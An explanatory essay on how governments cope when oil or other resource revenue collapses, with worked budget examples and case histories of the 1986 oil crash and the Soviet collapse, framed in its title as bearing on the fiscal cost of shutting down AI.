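# Fiscal and political crises when resource revenue suddenly collapses, and what they imply for shutting down AI

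## What resource revenue is and how a budget absorbs its loss

Some governments fund much of their spending by selling oil, gas or minerals. Their income depends on a world price they do not set, and on wells, pipelines and ports that a war or an accident can close. It can halve within months, while the salaries and pensions it paid for stay the same. Some states have come through such a collapse with a few lean years, while others have defaulted or gone through runaway inflation or a change of regime. The same accounting applies to any income that can vanish at once, so these episodes also bear on whether a government that taxes AI companies could afford to shut AI down.

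### Resource rent and the rentier state

Resource rent is the income from a resource above what it costs to produce, including a normal return on capital. *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* (Malik, 2017) similarly defines rents as profit beyond the usual return on capital, land and labour. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and sells for $80, the rent is $60. If the price halves to $40 and the cost stays the same, the rent falls by two thirds, to $20. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* (2015), commodity booms and busts can shift prices by 40 to 80% for as long as a decade.

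The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 paper on Iran under the Shah. He used it for countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad, mainly from oil but also from fees for ships in the Suez Canal or for oil that crosses a country by pipeline. In the 1950s Middle Eastern governments won a larger share of the rents that had gone to the oil companies. This let them start big spending programmes without taxing their own people, and without the inflation or shortage of foreign currency that usually stops a government that spends too fast. Oil production also had few links to the rest of the economy, so the income came in whether or not anything else grew. Mahdavy was describing a boom, but his argument also implies that a state that loses its rent has few taxes to fall back on and runs short of foreign currency at the same time.

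*The Rentier State* (Beblawi, Chatelus and Luciani, 1987) built this into a broader account of how oil income shapes a state. In his chapter, *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) named four features of a rentier state: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people take part in producing it, and the government is its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this description closely. Oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue and employed no more than 2 or 3% of their workers. Luciani contrasted productive states, which depend on a domestic economy, with allocative states, which hand out money from elsewhere. Beblawi described an oil state's budget as a promise to spend with almost no tax on anyone, and wrote that citizens who pay almost no tax are "far less demanding" about having a say in government.

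Malik thinks the theory is too general and blames oil too much, since Egypt, Jordan and Syria have many of the same problems without vast amounts of oil. That dispute is mostly about why countries stay poor or undemocratic. It doesn't affect the fiscal point, which is that a rentier state gets a large part of its income from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work and spending.

### Why spending goes up more easily than it comes down

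The IMF found that in resource-rich countries, a 10% rise in commodity prices added an average of 1.2 percentage points to real government spending growth. Spending responded less when prices fell.

According to Chirkova's *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (2017), boom money tends to go to pensions, public salaries (especially for the police and the army), a growing number of state employees, infrastructure, and energy subsidies. The state pays a new civil servant for decades, and where it is the main employer, a dismissed one has nowhere else to work. Chirkova cites a World Bank calculation that up to 80% of Gulf citizens worked in the public sector in the 1990s. Pensioners have planned their lives around the income they were promised. A fuel subsidy reaches nearly everyone with a car or a stove, and they see prices rise overnight when the government removes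 it.

Half-built projects are also hard to cut, because stopping a bridge at 60% saves the other 40% of the cost but leaves no usable bridge. Construction is still an easier target than wages, since nobody receives a monthly payment from an unbuilt bridge, and the IMF found that capital spending follows commodity prices even more closely than total spending does. Chirkova reports older research by the economist Alan Gelb, who pointed out that governments may have no money to maintain finished projects in a downturn, so those projects wear out faster.

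If spending holds up in a downturn, the IMF's average does not show whether the government is afraid to cut or has savings and does not need to. Governments also cannot resist cuts forever. In the price bust of the 1980s, public spending fell by a third or more in several countries, including Iran and Saudi Arabia.

### Six ways to fill the gap

Suppose a state spends 100 a year. Oil brings in 60 and taxes bring in 40. Then the oil price halves and, leaving production costs aside for simplicity, oil income drops to 30. The fiscal gap, meaning planned spending minus the revenue that still comes in, is now 30. For any state whose budget balanced before the loss, this must hold:

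lost revenue = spending cuts + new taxes + savings used + new debt + money created + arrears

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds every year whatever the government decides. "New taxes" means the extra money they bring in, and "new debt" means borrowing from anyone except the central bank. The equation holds even if the finance ministry does nothing, because unpaid bills are counted in the last term.

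Savings are the quickest of the painless sources, because a government can sell the foreign bonds in its reserve fund within days. But it can be unclear how much money is really available. Many sovereign wealth funds, the state investment funds where oil exporters keep their savings, lack clear rules for withdrawals, according to Malik. The IMF also found that some countries, such as Ghana and Trinidad and Tobago, built up assets in funds while borrowing extensively to finance deficits, so their savings were partly borrowed money.

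Borrowing takes weeks if the government already sells bonds regularly, and months if it has to negotiate. Lenders stop lending when they doubt they will be repaid, and the lost revenue that makes the government need a loan also gives them reason to doubt it. After war disrupted Gulf energy exports in early 2026, the IMF (2026) described higher borrowing costs, often in countries that already had little room for manoeuvre. By November oil prices were weakening as credit became more expensive, according to MEED's *Oil surplus to test government spending in the Gulf* (2026). A state's buffer is the cash it can raise quickly from savings, reserves and unused borrowing capacity. The borrowing capacity can shrink before the state has used any of it.

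Spending cuts and new taxes take time. A minister can freeze hiring or halt a road project within weeks, but changing a pension law may take a year or more, and cuts can go only as far as voters, soldiers and civil servants will tolerate. A new tax needs a law, collectors, and records of who earns what, and a state that has lived on oil with almost no taxes has had little reason to develop these. *Oil Rents, Tax Revenues and the Shadow Economy* (2020), an ERF policy brief covering 124 countries from 1991 to 2015, suggests that falling oil income may not make states tax harder, once the shadow economy (business hidden from the tax office) is taken into account.

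The last two items, monetary financing and arrears, need nobody's consent, at least at first. Monetary financing means paying for government spending with money newly created by the central bank, and it can start in a day. It becomes less effective when people expect prices to rise and get rid of the currency as soon as they receive it, because each new batch then buys less than the one before. Arrears are salaries, supplier bills or debts that a government has not paid on time. They begin as soon as the government runs out of cash, and they are in effect a forced loan from the people it owes. Contractors respond by stopping work or by charging more next time to cover the expected delay. Teachers and soldiers may wait a few months for their pay, but the government still owes them the money afterwards.

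### Three years with savings, and three years without

If the oil price stayed low for three years and savings had to cover the whole gap of 30 a year, a fund of 40 would run out after sixteen months and a fund of 5 after two months.

In this example, both governments are equally able to reform. Each cuts spending by 5 in the first year, 10 in the second and 18 in the third, and raises 0, 3 and then 6 in new taxes, all measured against the original budget. The table shows one way the rest of the example could go. The numbers are invented and exclude interest.

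| | Savings of 40, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Savings of 5, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cuts | 5 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| New taxes | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Savings used | 22 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| New debt | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Money created | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Arrears | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

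The richer state has paid every salary, but it ends with an empty fund, a debt of 8, and another 6 to find in year four. The poorer state has borrowed 15, printed 15 and left 13 unpaid. It made the same reforms but had 35 less in savings, so it ended with 35 more in debt, new money and unpaid bills. These figures understate the poorer state's problem, because printing money raises prices, including those the state itself has to pay.

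If the poorer state refuses to print money or skip bills, it needs another 8 of cuts in the first year, 13 in all. If investment makes up 20 of the budget and the other 80 goes on wages, pensions, subsidies and interest, the state has to stop nearly two thirds of all construction at once. If lenders also turn it away, the cut rises to 25, which is more than the whole investment budget, so some of it has to come out of pay or pensions.

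The larger fund helps only because the government used the time to make reforms. If it had spent 30 in the first year and waited for the oil price to recover, by month sixteen it would have had no reforms and no money, and would have been worse off than the poorer state was at that point.

### The other shortage: hard currency

An oil exporter needs both local currency and hard currency, which is money such as the dollar that foreign sellers and lenders accept. Oil buyers pay in dollars, but the government pays salaries in local currency, so it sells its dollars to the central bank, which sells them on to importers. When oil income falls, the government runs short of local currency for salaries, and the country runs short of hard currency. The central bank can print local currency but has to obtain hard currency from elsewhere. An IMF mission to Algeria made this distinction when it warned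 that both "fiscal and external buffers" were eroding, according to Arab News' *IMF urges Algeria to undertake sizable fiscal consolidation as buffers erode* (2026).

Devaluation links the two shortages, and it helps a budget to the extent that the government earns more dollars than it spends. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of local money and the remaining oil income is $30. If the central bank moves the rate to 1.5 units per dollar, the same $30 becomes 45 units, and the budget gap shrinks from 30 to 15, provided the government spends no dollars itself. If 20 of the 100 units it spends go to foreign debt and imported grain, that bill rises to 30 units, and the gap shrinks only to 25.

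A weaker currency also eases the dollar shortage, because imports become more expensive and people buy fewer of them. A teacher's salary then buys less, which amounts to a pay cut that no minister had to approve. A government can prevent this for a while by holding the exchange rate fixed, but it has to spend reserves to defend the rate. The IMF cites research on 64 resource-rich countries in which those with a fixed rate and no fiscal buffers grew fastest in the boom and suffered most after the bust.

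### Price shocks and volume shocks

A price shock reduces what each barrel earns, while a volume shock prevents the state from producing or selling the barrels at all. Analysts usually measure a government's exposure by its break-even price, the oil price at which its budget balances. Alagos (2026), in *Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook*, reported on its use to distinguish between the Gulf states. The measure suits price shocks. If the invented state earns its 60 of oil revenue at $80 a barrel, each dollar of the price brings in 0.75, and the break-even price is (100 − 40) ÷ 0.75, or $80. Cutting spending by 15 would lower it to $60.

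But this calculation assumes that the number of barrels exported stays the same. If a blockade halves exports, each dollar of the oil price brings in half as much revenue, so the break-even price doubles to $160. If exports stop, no price will balance the budget.

A high oil price helps a budget only if the country can export its oil, as the Gulf states found in 2026. Oil prices rose by more than 30% in the weeks after the Iran war began on February 28, according to The National's *IMF lowers Middle East growth forecast over Iran war shock* (2026), and in April the IMF sharply cut its growth forecasts for the countries directly affected by the war, many of them oil exporters. The IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook Update* (2026) cited disrupted energy production and exports, along with damage to air traffic, logistics and financial markets. Another export route can protect a budget as much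 as a savings fund can. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman had such routes, as Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026) reported in October, while Bahrain, with lower reserves than its neighbours, faced an economic contraction of 11.3%.

Devaluation does not help when oil income stops completely. The invented state then has a gap of 60, and moving the exchange rate to 1.5 widens it to 70, because the government still has bills to pay in dollars and no dollar income to offset their higher cost in local currency. No government can cut 60% of its spending or build a tax system in a month. It can draw on its savings and borrow from lenders who believe that the port will reopen. After that, it can only print money and leave bills unpaid.

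## Spending cuts and unrest after the 1986 oil price collapse

A barrel of oil sold for about $27 at the end of 1985 and about $12 the following July. Every exporter faced this shock at the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare. Saudi Arabia drew on its savings and stopped building. Algeria cut imports and let wages fall behind prices. It had deadly riots in 1988 and a civil war from 1992. Venezuela put off its harshest measures until 1989, when they set off days of rioting. Indonesia also depended on oil but had no upheaval.

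### Why the price fell

*Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that the real price of oil more than tripled in 1973–74 and doubled again in 1979–80. Buyers needed years to respond, because they first had to replace cars, boilers and power stations. *A Study on the Role of Saudi Arabia as a Swing Producer* (Kang, 2012) reports that oil use in the rich OECD countries fell by 17% between 1979 and 1983. High prices also made it worth drilling in difficult places such as the North Sea, where British and Norwegian output rose from 2.2 million barrels a day in 1980 to 3.5 million in 1985. OPEC, the exporters' cartel, could sell only what the world still wanted after other producers had sold all they could, so demand for its oil fell by nearly 40% in three years.

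OPEC tried to support the oil price by producing less. In March 1982 it set its first formal production ceiling, 18 million barrels a day, and divided it among its members. Several members exceeded their quotas, selling the extra barrels at a price the others were supporting. At the end of 1982 Libya was pumping 1.8 million barrels a day against a quota of 0.75 million, and Iran was pumping more than twice its quota.

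Saudi Arabia made up the difference as the "swing producer", the one that adjusts its output to keep the price steady. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described most of the other members as free riders on Saudi Arabia's cuts. The table combines Kang's figures with the Carnegie Endowment's output figure for 1980 and Gately's price for 1986. The prices in different rows are for different types of oil, which can change them by a dollar or two.

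| Period | Oil price (dollars a barrel) | Saudi output (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 36 | more than 10 |
| 1983 | 28 | 5.1 |
| 1984 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 1985 | 28 in January, 27 in December | 3.4 on average, 2.3 in August |
| Summer 1986 | 12 | about 6 |

In June 1985 King Fahd warned that Saudi Arabia would no longer tolerate other OPEC members cheating on their quotas. His oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, told OPEC's executive council that if others exceeded their quotas, the kingdom would put more oil on the market too. The cheating continued, and Saudi output doubled between August and October. Many OPEC countries also began selling on "netback" terms, which based the price of crude on what the refined products later sold for and guaranteed the refiner a margin, so refiners could keep buying in a falling market without risking their profit.

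The Saudi leaders knew the price would fall. Analysts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis, tired of being fall guys, get serious about oil price war* thought the Saudis would accept a crash if it forced other producers into lasting agreements on output and prices. Gately's simulation of the oil market suggests why this looked reasonable. To keep the price at $26, Saudi Arabia and its Gulf neighbours would have had to hold back output well into the 1990s. At $18, they would sell enough extra oil to earn about as much in 1986 and more in the years after. Their revenue would fall heavily only at $10, by almost 20%. Gately assumed that other OPEC members such as Algeria, Nigeria and Venezuela would pump no more in 1986 than in 1985, so any price cut would reduce their revenue.

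Accounts differ on why Saudi Arabia decided to sell more oil. The former OPEC official Fadhil Chalabi, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook*, named lost income, lost market share and a shortage of the gas that comes up with the oil. Kang thinks money was not the reason, because the price had been steady until the summer of 1985, and argues that the kingdom needed arms and American protection against Iran. But revenue depends on the number of barrels sold as well as the price, and by Kang's own figures Saudi government revenue more than halved between 1981 and 1984. Security may have added to the pressure, but the loss of income seems reason enough for the decision.

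The price rose to around $18 in 1987, but the recovery did not last. Saudi output surged again in October 1988. The analyst Fereidun Fesharaki said in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All* that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted prices to crash.

### Saudi Arabia stops building

Gately estimated that Saudi revenue had fallen only slightly because the extra barrels almost made up for the lower price. That estimate used data only up to May 1986, and the official budget figures in Kang's study are much worse.

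| Billions of riyals | 1981 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 368 | 206 | 172 | 134 | 76 |
| Spending | 285 | 230 | 216 | 184 | 137 |
| Balance | +83 | −24 | −45 | −50 | −61 |

Revenue fell by 43% in 1986, leaving it 79% below its 1981 level. Four fifths of that five-year loss came before the 1986 price crash, largely because the kingdom was selling much less oil, a reduction it had in effect imposed on itself.

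Spending cuts covered half of the loss between 1981 and 1986. The other half turned a large budget surplus into a large deficit. The deficits from 1983 to 1986 totaled 180 billion riyals, or about $50 billion, but the surpluses of the previous four years had totaled 221 billion. The government could therefore draw down the foreign assets it had bought during the boom, and it did not start selling bonds to cover its deficits until 1988.

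The cuts fell almost entirely on construction and industry. According to Kang, spending on infrastructure fell from 257 billion riyals in the 1980–85 development plan to 101 billion in the 1985–90 plan, and spending on economic projects fell from 192 billion to 71 billion. Spending on education and training stayed at 115 billion, and on health and social services at about 62 billion. Foreigners probably held many of the lost construction jobs. They had filled 1.13 million of the 1.42 million jobs added between 1980 and 1985, and they could be sent home.

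Saudi Arabia still went through a severe slump, and the IMF counts it among several exporters whose economies shrank by an average of 1% a year in the bust. But most citizens kept their public jobs and services, and the monarchy faced no mass revolt. The government's savings mattered most here, and they depended on its earlier political choice to leave revenue unspent, including almost a third of it in 1980.

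### Algeria's austerity and the riots of October 1988

Algeria had no such cushion. In 1986 its budget revenue from oil and gas fell by about half, according to an IMF review of the country's reforms (1998). The government refused to ask the IMF for help and made deep cuts on its own. In *Strategic Adjustment and Stabilisation in a Hydrocarbon Exporter*, Siabdelhadi and Green (1988) calculated that cuts in imports and public spending covered 70 to 75% of the losses in 1986–87. The government protected basic services and the countryside, but not real wages. Siabdelhadi and Green judged the policy a success, helped by the recovery in oil prices.

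Their verdict came out in January 1988, nine months before the riots, and left out the quarter or more of the loss that the cuts did not cover. The government had no domestic financial market to borrow from, so it covered the rest by printing money and borrowing abroad. By 1988 the deficit was 13.7% of GDP, according to the IMF. Foreign debt rose from 30% of GDP in 1985 to 41% in 1988, and debt payments more than doubled as a share of exports.

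The import cuts saved hard currency but also stopped factories from getting parts and materials. The economy shrank in both 1987 and 1988 (Leopardi 2019, *Algeria and the Washington Consensus*). Mahfoud Bennoune, who had directed an Algerian planning institute, told Abraham (1990, *Algeria's Facade of Democracy*) that wages had stood still for three years while prices rose by at least 45% on official figures, so a salary bought about 31% less. He also said that around a quarter of the workforce had no job. FUHEM's *Argelia, las raíces económicas de la crisis* reports that the prices of some goods rose by 40% between January and October 1988 after the government cut their subsidies.

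In November 1986, student protests in Constantine led to riots across eastern Algeria, as MERIP's *Chadli's Perestroika* (1990) reported. On the evening of 4 October 1988, after a series of strikes, young men in Algiers began attacking state shops, banks and party offices. The riots spread to other cities, and the army fired on the crowds. The government admitted to 159 deaths. Diplomats and hospital officials estimated at least 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), and Bennoune gave a range of 305 to 700.

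The lost oil revenue explains the timing of the austerity and much of its severity, but Algeria was already in trouble. According to Addi, the combined deficits of state-owned companies more than quadrupled between 1973 and 1978, when oil was expensive, and reached 110 billion dinars in 1987. Leopardi notes that foreign debt payments had reached $3.9 billion a year by 1982, and drought and locusts ruined harvests in the years before the riots. MERIP's *Algeria's Food Security Crisis* (1990) lists the fall in oil and gas revenue alongside strikes, unemployment, inflation and bad housing.

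Bennoune put most of the blame on President Chadli Benjedid, who had broken up the big state companies after 1980. Bennoune was defending an industrial policy he believed in, so his account is partisan, but the break-up did come before the price fell. He also suspected that the security services were involved in the riots, because police had removed files and weapons from their stations days earlier and then stayed off the streets. That evidence is circumstantial, and even if someone in the regime did start the riots, they grew because young people from the poorer districts joined in, eventually demanding jobs, housing and public services.

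### From riots to civil war

Benjedid responded with a new constitution in 1989 that ended the one-party system. The Islamic Salvation Front won more than half the votes in local elections in 1990 and won the first round of the parliamentary election in December 1991. In January 1992 the army forced Benjedid out and cancelled the second round. A civil war followed and lasted most of the decade.

The 1986 collapse helped cause the riots, which led Benjedid to open up the political system. But the generals chose to cancel the election themselves, and no fiscal gap forced them to. Higher oil revenue and tight spending had produced budget surpluses in 1989–91, the IMF found. Unemployment and poor living conditions outlasted the deficit, and Leopardi thinks they helped the Islamists win.

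Algeria's finances became desperate again in 1993–94, when debt payments took about four fifths of export income and oil prices fell further. The military-backed government then accepted the IMF programme and debt rescheduling that the country had long resisted. Leopardi argues that this foreign money helped the regime survive by paying for the war and the regime's networks of supporters. A state that has collapsed into violence can still find lenders if foreign governments fear what might replace it.

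### Mexico and Nigeria: crises that began before 1986

In August 1982, almost four years before the crash, Mexico told its creditors that it could not pay. It had borrowed heavily against its new oil fields, and a rise in American interest rates made the debt unaffordable. In September 1985 an earthquake wrecked parts of the capital. Then income from oil exports fell from almost $15 billion in 1985 to just over $6 billion in 1986. According to Gately, Mexico also cut its output as the price fell, so it was selling less oil at a lower price.

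Mexico's government let the peso fall, made further cuts to investment, which it had already reduced after 1982, and agreed a programme with the IMF that allowed extra lending if oil prices fell further. The economy shrank by nearly 4% in 1986, and inflation passed 100%. In the 1988 presidential election, the ruling party, which had governed since 1929, faced a serious challenge from Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who had recently left it. The party claimed victory after a count that many Mexicans considered fraudulent, and it held the presidency until 2000. Six years of falling wages probably won Cárdenas more support than the oil price alone, but the loss of oil revenue in 1986 made any recovery before the election much harder.

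Nigeria's two military coups, at the end of 1983 and in August 1985, came before the oil price collapsed, so the collapse could not have caused them. Nigeria also helped cause the collapse. In 1983 it cut its oil price by $5.50 a barrel to compete with North Sea oil, and by Kang's figures it produced about 200,000 barrels a day over its quota from late 1984 to the end of 1985. By then the government already owed foreign suppliers large sums in overdue payments.

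General Ibrahim Babangida, who led the second coup, invited a public debate on whether to take an IMF loan. Most Nigerians who took part opposed it. He rejected the loan, but in mid-1986 he adopted a structural adjustment programme with many of the policies the IMF would have required. The government auctioned foreign currency, cut fuel subsidies and abolished the state boards that bought farmers' crops. The naira fell from about a dollar in 1985 to about a quarter of a dollar by 1987. This roughly quadrupled both the naira value of oil income and the naira cost of imports and foreign debt.

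Students and the urban poor rioted against the programme in 1989, and dozens of people died. Babangida stayed in power for another four years, until the uproar after he annulled the 1993 presidential election. As in Algeria, a ruler's refusal to accept a vote brought on the worst political crisis.

### Venezuela's delay and the Caracazo

Venezuela had already used up most of its borrowing capacity when oil prices collapsed in 1986. Oil brought in about 60% of government revenue on average, according to Restuccia, in *The History of Venezuela*, and the country had also borrowed during the boom. Public debt rose from below 10% of GDP until the mid-1970s to close to 100% in the mid-1980s, and most of the new debt was foreign. Income per person had been falling since 1978. Venezuela devalued its currency and imposed capital controls in 1983, and defaulted in 1986.

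President Jaime Lusinchi's government nevertheless kept spending after 1986 and sold dollars cheaply to favoured importers, which kept many prices down but drained the central bank's reserves. Carlos Andrés Pérez, president during the 1970s boom, won the 1988 election, and many voters hoped he would bring the good years back. He took office in February 1989, found the usable reserves almost gone, and two weeks later announced an IMF-backed package that freed most prices, floated the currency and doubled the price of petrol.

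Bus drivers raised fares by more than the government had allowed. On the morning of 27 February, commuters in Guarenas, a town outside Caracas, refused to pay, and by evening crowds were looting shops across the capital. Pérez sent in the army. The government counted 276 dead in what became known as the Caracazo, and other estimates are much higher. Inflation reached 80% that year. Army officers attempted two coups in 1992. Hugo Chávez, who later became president, led the first.

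The lost oil revenue made some cut in living standards unavoidable. Venezuelans took much of that cut within a few weeks, three years after the oil price fell, because the government had used its reserves to put off reform, like the invented state that spent its fund while waiting for the price to recover. When the reserves ran out, the government had no money left to phase in the price rises or compensate the poor, and it was asking for sacrifices from people who had just voted for the opposite.

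### What Indonesia did differently

At the start of the 1980s, oil and gas supplied well over half of the Indonesian government's revenue and most of the country's exports. President Suharto's government began to adjust in 1983, when prices were slipping. It devalued the rupiah, postponed several large industrial projects, and passed laws for a simpler income tax and a value-added tax, which it began to collect in 1985. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, Indonesia already had the beginnings of a tax system that did not depend on oil.

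In 1986 Indonesia's government froze civil servants' pay, cut investment again and devalued the currency by 31%, which made plywood, textiles and other Indonesian goods cheaper abroad. It also reduced the tariffs and licences that had held exporters back, making it easier for them to buy imports, whereas Algeria had cut off the imports its factories needed. By 1988 Indonesia earned more from other exports than from oil and gas.

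Indonesia had also spent part of its boom income on irrigation, fertiliser and better rice seed, and by the mid-1980s it grew nearly all its own rice. A weaker currency therefore raised the price of staple food less than it would have in Algeria, which Bennoune said was importing about $2 billion of food a year.

Indonesia had also kept up payments on its heavy foreign debt, and Japan, the World Bank and other lenders gave it new loans when it needed them. The army and strict limits on political parties made protest dangerous, so the lack of protest is poor evidence that people accepted the cuts. But repression cannot explain the whole difference between Indonesia and Algeria, because Algeria was a one-party state and also had a powerful army.

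## Foreign borrowing and the Soviet collapse, 1985-1991

The Soviet Union was the world's largest oil producer when the price collapsed in 1986. By the end of 1991 it had broken up into fifteen countries. The economist Yegor Gaidar, who took charge of Russia's economic policy in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, later argued that foreign debt linked the two events. His critics agree that losing oil income hurt, but they put more weight on a campaign against drinking that cost the state much of its vodka tax revenue, on subsidies nobody dared to cut, on Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms, or on nationalism in the republics.

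### Gaidar's argument, from grain to Western credit

In *The Soviet Collapse*, a lecture published in 2007, Gaidar started his account with farming. Stalin had taken the peasants' land and grain by force around 1930, and Soviet agriculture never fully recovered. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the state's grain purchases from its farms stayed at about 65 million tons a year, while the cities gained 80 million people. In 1963 the government spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of foreign grain. Grain imports rose from 2.2 million tons in 1970 to 44.2 million in 1985, according to figures cited in Ermolaev's *The Formation and Evolution of the Soviet Union's Oil and Gas Dependence* (2017).

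The Soviet Union needed hard currency to buy foreign grain, but it made few manufactured goods that Western customers would buy. Nikolai Ryzhkov, Gorbachev's prime minister, complained that "no one will take our machinery production". It sold oil instead. Output in Western Siberia grew twelvefold in the twelve years after 1970, and rising prices in the 1970s multiplied what each barrel earned. Gaidar described how an earlier prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, would phone the head of the Siberian oil industry and ask for three million tons above the plan because the country was short of bread. Oil came to supply 80% of hard-currency earnings, according to American Affairs.

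In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop restricting its oil output, and the price of oil collapsed. Gaidar put the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year and thought the leaders had three ways to cover it. They could make their Eastern European allies pay for oil in hard currency instead of goods. That would have meant giving up the empire won in the Second World War, and a general secretary who proposed it in 1985 would have risked his job. They could cut food imports by $20 billion, which Gaidar said would have required rationing as strict as in wartime. Or they could cut the arms industry, on which whole cities depended for work. He said the leadership never seriously considered cutting either food imports or arms.

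The Soviet Union borrowed instead, while Western banks still trusted it. In 1989 the government tried to bring 300 banks together for a large loan. Only five agreed, offering a twentieth of the money it needed, and Deutsche Bank and others warned that commercial lenders would provide no more. That left Western governments, which could attach political conditions. According to Gaidar, Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion from them and could not expect it if he sent troops against protesters in Poland. When Soviet forces tried to retake control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments told him he could do as he liked in his own country but should not expect the credit. Even if the hardliners who tried to seize power that August had found soldiers willing to clear the streets, they would have had no grain for the cities and nobody to lend them the money for it.

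Gaidar supported the end of this account with internal documents. At a meeting in Ryzhkov's office about oil deliveries for 1991, Yuri Maslyukov, the head of the state planning committee, said that oil was the country's only source of hard currency. He warned that unless the government acted, the next year might be "beyond our worst nightmares". On 26 November 1991, the state foreign trade bank reported that it had run out of liquid hard currency.

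These papers are good evidence that senior officials in 1990 and 1991 connected oil, debt and the survival of the state, but weaker evidence for 1985 to 1988, when the government still had choices. Gaidar also had a personal stake in how the collapse was explained. He freed Russian prices in January 1992, after which inflation destroyed many people's savings, and he wrote his history partly to rebut the belief that reformers had ruined a healthy country.

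### How oil income reached the budget

The Saudi government received its oil money directly. The Soviet state controlled both foreign trade and shop prices, so it collected its money through markups on exports and imports. The CIA's *USSR*, a June 1988 study of the Soviet budget, describes how state trading organisations bought oil and other exports from Soviet producers at low domestic prices and sold them abroad for 40 to 50% more. They spent the proceeds on imports, which the state sold at home for about twice what it had paid. Textiles and clothing sold for more than four times their foreign price.

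Suppose the state pays 100 rubles for a shipment of oil and sells it abroad for the equivalent of 145, making 45. It spends the 145 on foreign goods and sells them at home for 290, making another 145, or 190 in all. If the world price of oil halves, the same shipment brings in only 72.5, so the state loses 27.5 on the sale. It can now afford only half as many foreign goods, which it sells for 145, making 72.5. Its total profit is 45. Halving the oil price has cut the state's income from this trade by about three quarters, and half of that loss comes from lower tax revenue on imported goods such as shoes and coats.

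This case is simplified, since oil was only part of Soviet trade and the country could export more barrels to offset a lower price. But the pattern matches what Gorbachev told the party leadership in February 1988. He said revenue from selling imported goods at home had been 9 billion rubles lower in 1987 than in 1985, because a shortage of hard currency had forced the government to import less. The CIA estimated that total profits from foreign trade had fallen from 86.1 billion rubles to 75.3 billion over the same two years.

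The Soviet government could have raised revenue by borrowing abroad to buy consumer goods and selling them at home for rubles worth three or four times the loan. The CIA thought this made economic sense and that Western banks would gladly have lent the money. But Soviet officials told a visitor that they did not want to become another Poland, which had borrowed heavily in the 1970s and could not repay. They preferred to keep foreign loans for machinery.

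### What the price fall cost in hard currency

Gaidar's figure of $20 billion a year is too high if it refers to oil sold for hard currency. The CIA estimated that those sales averaged $15 billion a year in 1982-84, so the Soviet Union could not have lost $20 billion a year from them even if it had sold nothing. Ermolaev's figures give a rough estimate of the loss. Between 1985 and 1986, crude oil exports for hard currency rose from 28.9 to 32.1 million tons, but the price per barrel fell by almost half, so earnings from crude fell by about 43%. If income from all oil sales for hard currency fell from $15 billion in the same proportion, the loss was about $6.5 billion a year.

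Gaidar may have meant something broader. The finance minister, Boris Gostev, told the Politburo that low oil prices had cost the country 15 billion rubles in 1987, or about $24 billion at the official exchange rate. But that rate overvalued the ruble, and Soviet trade figures in rubles included oil sold to allies who did not pay in dollars. The dollar was also falling, so each one bought less from countries like West Germany. According to Ermolaev, a barrel of Soviet oil in 1988 bought only a quarter as much West German machinery as in 1985.

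The smaller figure changes the choice that Gaidar described. In 1985 grain sold for roughly $130 a ton, so the record import of 44 million tons cost less than $6 billion, and the leaders did not have to give up $20 billion of food. Much of the imported grain fed animals, so a partial cut would have reduced the supply of meat before bread. That would still have been dangerous for a government that had promised its people more meat, but much less severe than wartime rationing.

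The squeeze had also begun before the price collapsed. Olga Skorokhodova's essay in *Counter Shock*, edited by Basosi, Garavini and Trentin, describes a fall in Soviet oil output in 1984 and 1985. The easiest Siberian oil was running out, and severe weather in early 1985 held up production and pipelines. The country's hard-currency trade surplus fell from $4.4 billion in 1984 to under $1 billion in 1985, according to *USSR*, a 1986 CIA paper on the currency shortage. The volume shock came first, and the price shock followed within months. The government at first borrowed more and sold gold, the CIA reported. By February 1986 it was cutting orders for nearly all imports, including equipment for the oil and gas fields it depended on.

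The Soviet Union subsidized its allies most when oil prices were high and it could best afford to, so charging them more would have helped less after prices fell. At a Politburo meeting during the Polish crisis of the early 1980s, the deputy prime minister Ivan Arkhipov complained that Poland was getting 13 million tons of oil at 90 rubles a ton when the world price was 170, a subsidy of about a billion rubles, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *The Beginning of the End*. Ermolaev reports that in the mid-1980s the allies took about 60% of Soviet oil exports and paid $7 to $9 a barrel. By selling that oil elsewhere, the Soviet Union could have gained nearly $20 a barrel when the world price was $27, but only about $6 when it was $14, and the extra oil would have pushed the world price down further.

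Foreign debt rose from about $30 billion in 1985 to about $60 billion in 1990. This supports Gaidar's account of the borrowing, although in the early years the government chose to import less when it could have borrowed more. By 1989, when it wanted to borrow on a large scale, the banks were no longer willing to lend that much.

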